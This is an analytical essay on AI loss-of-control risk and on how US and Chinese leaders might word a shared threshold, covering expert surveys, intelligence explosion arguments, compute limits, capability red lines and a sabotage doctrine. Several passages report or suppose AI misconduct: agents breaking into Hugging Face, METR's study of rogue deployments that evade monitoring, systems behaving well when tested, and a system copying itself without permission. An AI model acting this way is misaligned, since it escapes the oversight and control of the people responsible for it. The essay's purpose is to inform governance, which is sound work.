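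Two governments could therefore watch the same incident and draw different lessons from it. Suppose that leaders A and B both start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that developers will fail to control superintelligence. Both think that an incident like July's was certain to happen if control was going to fail. A thinks it had a 50 per cent chance of happening even if developers were going to keep control, so A's estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. B thinks that careless engineering made it 90 per cent likely even in that case, so B's estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. Each knows that the other saw the incident, so it was public in Lewis's terms, but they drew different inferences from it and now disagree more than they did before.

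### How much harm a failure could do

July's agents caused a serious security breach, but people stopped them. A few months earlier, METR had studied a failure that could be harder to stop, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more resistant in the following months.

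METR's conclusion is useful because it separates what AI systems can do now from what they might do later. But a suspicious government would notice that each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and that METR held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think central. An American company's rivals, whether in Beijing or California, would have more reason to trust an inspection that no company could leave secretly.

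A more capable AI system can do more harm, almost by definition, but the amount of harm also depends on what people connect it to. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). They added that this could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decision-making or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. A government can therefore reduce some of the danger by keeping AI out of systems like these, even if its rivals do not.

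The claim that the first serious failure may be final also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence could overpower everyone who tried to correct it. Bengio argues that bargains hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and he compares humanity's position with that of the peoples of the Americas when Europeans arrived with better weapons. An AI system with any reason to stay switched on would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The argument is coherent, but its evidence comes from human history and from reasoning about goals. People have contained every incident described above, which is what one would expect whether or not an irreversible failure is coming.

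Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was one of several researchers who used to take comfort from the idea that AI would improve gradually, giving people a series of small failures to learn from. His change of mind carries some weight because he had long expected things to go fairly well, but it is one person's judgement.

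### When AI systems do the research

Whether people get a second chance depends partly on how fast AI improves. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would build better ones still, so that years of progress would take months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare for one. The 22 authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

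Part of their case is what AI systems already do. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that took a person seconds, and by 2026 tasks that took experts hours or days. By Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

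If AI did all the research, making the systems twice as efficient would double the number of artificial researchers that a company could run on the same computers. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, so a larger workforce might achieve no more than a smaller one did before. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, r. If r is above 1, the growth in the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and progress accelerates. Progress continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1 and fades if it is below 1.

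Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The evidence behind the estimates is thin, and a fairly small error at the lower end would put r below 1.

Limits on computing power and the time needed for training could also prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if tests have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training a new system can also take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows mathematically that growth can race towards infinity only if the time between generations of AI rapidly approaches zero. If every generation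 needed a three-month training run, there could be only four a year, however clever the researchers were. Developers may be able to avoid part of that wait by repeatedly improving a system they have already trained. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever racing towards infinity, so progress could still be too fast to manage even if the most extreme case is ruled out.

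Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would make a loss of control more likely, because people who no longer do the research may lose the chance and the skill to spot faults. A flawed system could also pass its flaws on to its successors. Chan and colleagues call these effects uncertain, and note that AI could also speed up safety research. An intelligence explosion would not by itself show that people had lost control. Their paper supports taking that possibility seriously, but it doesn't give leaders a date or a probability of catastrophe.

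### What experts estimate

Campaigners usually turn to surveys for probabilities. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part. The question campaigners quote most is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, counts 1,321 answers to it. The median answer was 5 per cent.

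AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 people answered, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority of very worried researchers pulled it up. The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model falls between the two figures, but they apply it to a state that races, whereas the survey asked about AI in general.

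Only about a tenth of the people whom AI Impacts approached took part. If the other nine-tenths would have given an average of 2 per cent, the average for everyone approached would have been under 4 per cent. Nobody knows what they would have said, and they might be more worried than those who replied. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have underrated the method because they misunderstood it. But even with a perfect sample, the answers would depend on how the questions were worded. In 2023, researchers who were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the figure for AI advances of any kind. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so small changes in wording can evidently affect the results as much as respondents' views do.

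For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures against them. With practical safeguards in place, five remained above 10 per cent. The highest estimate, 21.5 per cent without further measures, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and copying themselves.

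These results concern events far smaller than extinction, although they have sometimes appeared beside predictions of it. A million people are about one in every 8,000 alive, and a single severe hurricane can do 100 billion dollars of damage. The category of dangerous capabilities also covers deliberate misuse of AI by people, so its estimate does not measure loss of control alone. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 18 risks into a total, because they overlap. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but still 10 per cent if all 18 described the same catastrophe.

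| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| 1,489 AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| 272 experts on AI and its risks | Late 2025 | More than a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |

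Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. People who work on the technology have recently given much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI has reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that these figures rest on different assumptions. Irving's statement, for example, included no deadline.

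Irving was also one of twelve current and former employees of AI companies who appeared in a series of interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Such interviews show that some well-informed people are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their estimates of the risk came to about 10 per cent. He warns that these are not independent judgements, since the published surveys were probably in the models' training data. Two governments would therefore learn very little if each asked its own country's AI system and they received similar numbers.

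### The case that the danger is overstated

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the world over decades, like electricity or the internet, because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn and regulators have to catch up. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because a clever system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows. People decide how much access to give it, and they can monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it, as they already do with other dangerous equipment.

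The Hugging Face incident is a problem for this view because one of the world's leading AI companies failed to restrict and monitor its own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can reply that it was a familiar kind of security failure, and that companies usually improve their security after an embarrassment. A harder problem is that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would give society time to adjust to AI products, but it wouldn't slow a company using AI to build its next AI system.

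Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He has long maintained that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world well enough and cannot plan well in it. If he is right, companies using current methods will not build superintelligence. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he did not take part in the paper by Chan and colleagues.

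Bengio replies that nobody can rule out that a fairly small addition to current methods would be enough. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had expected its abilities to be decades away. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a machine has "true" intelligence, only what problems it can solve. An AI system could become dangerous without having every human ability, because matching the best AI researchers at their job might be enough to set off rapid improvement. Progress on research tasks since 2023 has made LeCun's position harder to defend, but doing well on day-long tasks doesn't prove that a system could run a company or outwit a state.

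Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and that they tempt AI companies because they help with recruitment. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in her Palisade interview that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. A company does benefit if investors think its product could change the world. But that benefit doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A speaker's motive also doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and it matters here mainly because a rival government can use it as an excuse not to listen.

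Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised the probability estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can estimate the risk of a bridge collapse from the physics of steel. Neither method works for superintelligence, which has no past cases and no settled theory. There is also no good way to tell which forecasters are skilled. If one puts the chance of extinction this year at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent, a year without extinction would not show whose estimate was better.

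Some forecasters try to answer this objection by testing themselves on questions whose answers can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then scores their accuracy over time. People who predict next year's AI systems well may deserve more trust about later ones, but that skill might not extend to an event unlike any other. *Bloomberg* called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of. According to Insider.gr's version of the *Bloomberg* article, nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and the next best answer is probably not, though the odds are troublingly high.

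Bengio argues that uncertainty of this kind is a reason for caution. Given the stakes, he thinks people who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence, and so far they have not. But a government that fears its rival's superintelligence more than its own can use the same rule to justify racing, like the president in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Disagreement about how fast AI will advance affects leaders differently from disagreement about whether anyone can control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects superintelligence to escape control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The second expects its owner to control it and dominate the world. The third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the economy or the balance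 of power. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, runs ControlAI, so the paper is not neutral, but its division is helpful. The first two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance. Evidence that an intelligence explosion is near should worry both, and might persuade a leader who expects domination to race harder. Only evidence that nobody could control the result gives that leader a reason to stop.

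### What people know about each other's fears

Many ordinary people already tell pollsters that they accept the warning. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so people can evidently hold this fear and carry on much as before. The phrase "somewhat likely" is also vague, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it.

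The Chinese public views AI more favourably than the American public does, though surveys of general attitudes are weak evidence of what people think about extinction. In an Ipsos survey included in Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. An American president who wanted to pause AI development could point to voters who share his fears, while a Chinese leader might have to explain the danger to a public that mostly likes the technology, although he would not have to win an election.

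AI researchers increasingly favour restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't tell us whether they would want one country or company to stop alone. Irving told Reuters that AI companies could stop unilaterally, and that they overstate how far their situation is purely a coordination problem. If he is right, a company that says it would pause if its rivals did may be making an excuse for continuing when it wants to continue anyway.

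All these surveys asked people what they themselves expected or wanted, which does little to create common knowledge. The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, could do more. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. By the end, participants have a good idea of what the group thinks and know that the others have seen the same results.

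American and Chinese officials could do the same. Anonymity would let them admit fears they would not express in front of their superiors, and exchanging reasons might show whether they disagreed about the evidence or had only interpreted the question differently. But anonymity would also limit what each side learned. A president might find out that half of the officials on the other side were frightened, but not whether their leader was one of them.

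## Ways of wording the threshold for political leaders

If officials learned that they shared a fear, they would still have to write down what neither side may do. Campaigners, scientists and strategists have proposed at least eight wordings, from a single sentence about priorities to a threat to sabotage data centres. Some are easy to sign because they forbid nothing, while others would stop work that companies are already doing.

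Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Can a government defend the wording before a rival's scientists on present evidence?
2. Can anyone see the line coming before an AI system crosses it?
3. Can a rival check that the other side has kept to it?
4. Will it still be in the right place when methods improve?
5. Would a leader who wants to stay ahead accept it?

### Naming the danger

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The wording is easy to defend and to sign because it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. All three companies went on to build more powerful systems, which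 the statement did not rule out.

The sentence probably created common knowledge among people who follow the subject that many experts were worried. But nobody can tell from the list of names at what point any signatory would stop. ControlAI wanted heads of government to put similar words into speeches, election manifestos and summit communiqués. A rival would learn more from a president's signature than from a professor's, because voters could hold the president to it, but the signature still wouldn't set a limit.

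In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, make the much stronger claim that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. A leader who believed this would have no reason to race. But the incidents of 2026 don't show that every superintelligence would kill everyone, and a rival's scientists would need only one plausible exception to reject the claim.

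Some of their colleagues prefer a weaker premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance team, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Regulators already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. The weaker premise is easier to defend, but it gives leaders less reason to stop.

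The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It makes no predictions, so a leader can sign it without believing that catastrophe is coming and need only accept that scientists do not agree today that superintelligence would be safe, which is plainly true. The conditions also stay valid when methods change.

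The statement is hard to apply. No company announces when it moves from improving a chatbot to developing superintelligence, so a rival would not know when to object. The statement also does not specify which country's scientists must agree or which public must approve. If a Chinese academy declared the problem solved and the Chinese public were content, the Chinese government could say that both conditions had been met, and the US government would have no agreed way to show otherwise.

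The White House's use of "super intelligence" for AI of every kind makes the threshold harder to word. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Trump made this usage official with an order on 29 September 2026. Any text between the US and Chinese governments would therefore have to define the term or avoid it.

Still, the Chinese press can discuss a conditional ban. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries an interview in which Zeng discusses the proposed prohibition with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The editors added that the views were not necessarily theirs, so the interview doesn't show that the government supports the proposal.

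### Counting operations

Inspectors can't measure superintelligence, but they can estimate how much computing a company uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could train an AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

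These limits are so low that the treaty would forbid anyone to train another system like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing systems. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose low numbers because a limit that is too high could be disastrous, while with one that is too low the world would lose only money and useful technology.

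The main advantage is that a rival could check compliance. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran continuously at 10^15 operations a second, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A single hidden cluster is therefore a small worry. But fifty clusters, if linked efficiently, would pass the upper limit in about two weeks, so the treaty would also depend on spies, whistleblowers and electricity records.

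It would be harder to stop researchers from finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, because ideas are much easier to hide than a warehouse full of chips. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year. A system that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years and about 10^24 in a little over four. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, and to check compliance partly by interviewing scientists.

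They do not expect leaders to accept all this soon. They concede that the political will does not exist and that the treaty would give up America's lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This supports including China, but an American president may see it as a reason not to give up any of the lead.

A compute threshold is far more acceptable when crossing it triggers tests instead of a ban. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed such a threshold in its 2026 report *The Essential Convergence*. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Systems in or above the band would face extra scrutiny if they also showed abilities well beyond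 those of earlier systems. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill already use figures near 10^26.

The Strategic Foresight Group's band begins at 100 times MIRI's upper limit. MIRI's limit is meant to prevent dangerous systems from existing, while the band is meant to decide which systems deserve a closer look, so the gap doesn't show that the two groups disagree about where catastrophe begins.

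The apparent agreement around 10^26 is also narrow. The Strategic Foresight Group would limit scrutiny to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. GCSP calls the fourth the most debated and the hardest to define. Two governments could adopt the band because both fear terrorists, without either accepting that superintelligence would threaten its owner.

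### Red lines on what a system can do

Limits on computing only approximate what people fear, which is what an AI system might do. In March 2024, scientists at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, tried to name the abilities directly. They proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
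- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

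The scientists compared the cooperation they wanted with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. A few months later, in Venice, they described AI safety as a global public good and called for emergency planning between governments. At the July 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others asked for red lines that inspectors could verify, covering both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

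These lines are easier to defend than a claim about extinction, because each describes a recognisable kind of harm and AI systems have already come close to some of them. They also depend less on how engineers build a system. For example, a program that copies itself to another company's computers crosses a line whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

But nobody can test a system's abilities before the system exists. Developers can test its smaller predecessors, and the system itself at intervals during training, but abilities may appear between tests. The system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* tries to deal with this by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems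 will not cross a line. Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network, so a strict reading would stop much current work, while a lenient one would let a company's own test results count as proof.

A rival would need access to the system itself. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling towers, but the images can't show whether the software inside can deceive its makers. Letting inspectors run their own tests raises the secrecy problem discussed earlier, and a government could give them a weaker version of the system to test.

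AI systems can also turn out to have already crossed red lines of this kind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one lawyer could argue that AI systems had crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and another could reply that the financial loss was not serious enough. If governments sign a red line and then decide that each awkward case doesn't count, they show each other that the line means little.

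The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, left governments to choose the lines but asked them to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 its supporters included more than 300 prominent people, 11 of them former heads of state or ministers, who no longer had the power to sign treaties. With less than six weeks left, the closest the two leading AI powers had come to an agreement was Trump's remark, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post about Chinese views of AI, notes that China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail. The remark was far from an operational agreement, and nothing suggested that one would follow by December.

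### A maximum probability

Engineers who build dams and nuclear reactors often work to a limit on risk, such as one serious accident in a million years of operation. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider the same approach for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A government or company would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities or safeguards would keep it below that level.

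Suppose a government will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that an AI system helps someone cause a pandemic. Experts think there is a 1 per cent chance that a capable terrorist group gets hold of the system, and a 2 per cent chance that the group succeeds if it does. The risk is then two in 10,000, so the company must halve it, perhaps by guarding the system better, before going ahead. People using this method must state their assumptions, and it applies equally to any future technology. But it relies on estimates like the 1 and 2 per cent, which Koessler and colleagues think are too unreliable to decide individual cases. They recommend using such estimates mainly to help set limits on capabilities.

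Campaigners often cite a precedent from the Second World War. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

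Hans Bethe, who had done some of the original calculations, rejected this account in 1976. He said that igniting the atmosphere had never been a question of probability, because it was impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report supports him. It found that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, even on assumptions that favoured a fire. Compton may have given Buck a number to express how sure he was, or she may have misunderstood him. Even people who admire the precedent disagree about the limit, and some later retellings give it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

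In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to artificial general intelligence ends in loss of control of the Earth, which he puts above 90 per cent. He and three colleagues had run games in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones, and the supervisors did badly when the gap in ability was large. Those games provide evidence about one way of keeping control, but estimating the probability of losing control of the Earth from them requires many further assumptions.

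If governments adopted a limit of three in a million, AI companies would have to stop. The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, 10 per cent, is more than 30,000 times that limit. Even a forecaster who was 99.9 per cent sure that all would go well would be putting the risk at more than 300 times the limit.

The comparison also shows why a probability is a poor threshold for rivals to share. Teller and Bethe disagreed at first, but both could work through the same physics and reach the same result. An American and a Chinese scientist have no equivalent calculation for superintelligence. A government that wants to continue can find an expert who gives a low number, and no inspection could prove the expert wrong. A limit that applies to each training run separately would also leave the total risk unlimited. A thousand runs, each with a three-in-a-million risk, would together carry a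 risk of about 0.3 per cent.

### Responses that rise with the risk

Some Chinese analysts doubt that any fixed line can last. One is Liu Chong, who directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. At the end of September 2026, days after Trump and Xi agreed to talk, Liu argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to mark a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, Choi reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Liu wants a system in which governments adjust their response as the risk changes.

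That requires both sides to use words the same way, so he would first have them agree on how much independent action counts as dangerous autonomy, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when companies should slow or stop training. Neither side would have to share its technology or adopt the other's industrial policy.

Liu is right that a single line can become obsolete, but his last item, the point at which training should stop, is itself a red line. Under a graded system, governments would have to agree on several lines instead of the one that a ban needs. Flexibility also gives a government that wants to continue more to argue about. The stakes will be highest when it is time to move from slowing to stopping, and that government can always say that the evidence is not yet clear.

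The idea is strongest at its lower levels, because governments could start using them before they agreed about superintelligence. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers for contact between Washington and Beijing, including an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission and an accident with serious physical or economic effects, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons, the two leaders should hear of it quickly. Put in order, these triggers already form the bottom of a ladder, and each time the two sides used it, they would learn how the other interprets the terms.

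The approach also fits what Chinese leaders say. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent loss of control. All three can work without a ban.

Other writers have proposed similar first steps. An essay in China-US Focus recommends a joint committee to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs, such as power-seeking and hostility to humans, with tests for each. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments first agree how to define an urgent safety concern. Scholars have some practice at defining terms. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since October 2019, and each has published three reports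 on terminology. This groundwork is useful, but it took nearly seven years, and nobody in those meetings could bind a government.

Liu's proposal also serves Chinese interests. He wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best systems are closed to outsiders. This would require the United States, which is ahead, to reveal more. American negotiators will notice the benefit to China, although it doesn't make Liu wrong.

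CICIR does not have a single view on red lines either. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li, writing as head of the institute's work on technology and cyber security, favours a multilateral framework that would cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines around it. Those lines would restrain how states compete, for example in military uses of AI. Liu's doubts are about lines that separate a safe AI system from a dangerous one, so both could be right.

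### A line backed by sabotage

Unlike the wordings so far, the threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) needs no agreement. It is any aggressive bid by one state for sole dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in the paper that a state which fears its rival's AI project can threaten to wreck it. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and end by bombing the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

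A leader who wants to stay ahead would dislike this line, but he might have to respect it because his rival can act on it without his consent. The line also doesn't depend on anyone believing that superintelligence would escape control. A state that expects its rival to keep control may be just as ready to attack for that reason.

The threat works only if it is common knowledge. Otherwise a rival might cross the line by accident because it doesn't know where the line is, or on purpose because it thinks the threat is a bluff. But "a bid for dominance" describes a motive, which is hard to infer from what other states can observe. The same data centre could train a system to design medicines or to defeat an army, and a decisive advance might come from a better method that satellites can't detect.

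Errors would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that two in every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies recognise 90 per cent of those but mistake 10 per cent of the ordinary projects for bids. Out of 100 projects, they would flag about two real bids and ten ordinary projects. If every flagged project were attacked, about 84 per cent of the attacks would hit ordinary projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. Those measures would reduce the danger, but they require much of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace.

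### The wordings side by side

The table gives a judgement on each wording. "Yes" means the wording does reasonably well, though it may still have some of the problems above.

| Wording | Defensible now? | Visible before crossing? | Can a rival check? | Valid as methods improve? | Acceptable to a leader who wants to stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of priority | Yes | There is no line | There is nothing to check | Yes | Yes, since it costs nothing |
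| Categorical claim, with training limits of 10^22 and 10^24 | The claim is hard to defend, the limits less so | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Only with limits on research too | No |
| Ban until safety is agreed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| Capability red lines | Yes | Sometimes, through tests during training | Only with access to the systems | Mostly | Perhaps, for weapons and cyberattacks |
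| Maximum probability | The principle, but not the numbers | No | No | Yes | Only if his own experts make the estimate |
| Compute band of 10^26 to 10^27 | Yes, as a trigger for tests | Yes | Partly | Only if lowered regularly | Yes |
| Graded responses | Yes | Yes at the lower levels | Partly, if companies report incidents | Yes, if governments keep revising the levels | Yes at the lower levels |
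| Threat of sabotage | The risk of attack, but not where the line lies | Often not | Only by spying | Unclear | No, but he may have no choice |

No wording does well on all five questions. Leaders can readily accept only wordings that forbid nothing or that trigger nothing more than tests and telephone calls. Any wording that would stop a dangerous project is hard to accept, hard to check, or both. MIRI's training limits are the easiest for a rival to verify, but they also require countries to give up the most.

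Who proposes a threshold can affect how it is received as much as what it says. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, *China Daily* described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. Brian Tse, who runs the safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. If he is right, a Chinese official might reject a limit proposed by Anthropic but accept the same limit from a joint panel.

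Which danger the text names also matters. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A text about loss of control may therefore be more widely accepted in China than one about superintelligence.

### One training run under four wordings

Suppose a company in country A plans to train a system for AI research using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its last system was trained with 10^26 operations and can finish research tasks that take an expert several days. In 3 out of 100 safety tests, that system copied itself to another computer without permission. The company will use the new system internally before selling it. Country B can see that the company's data centre is drawing more power.

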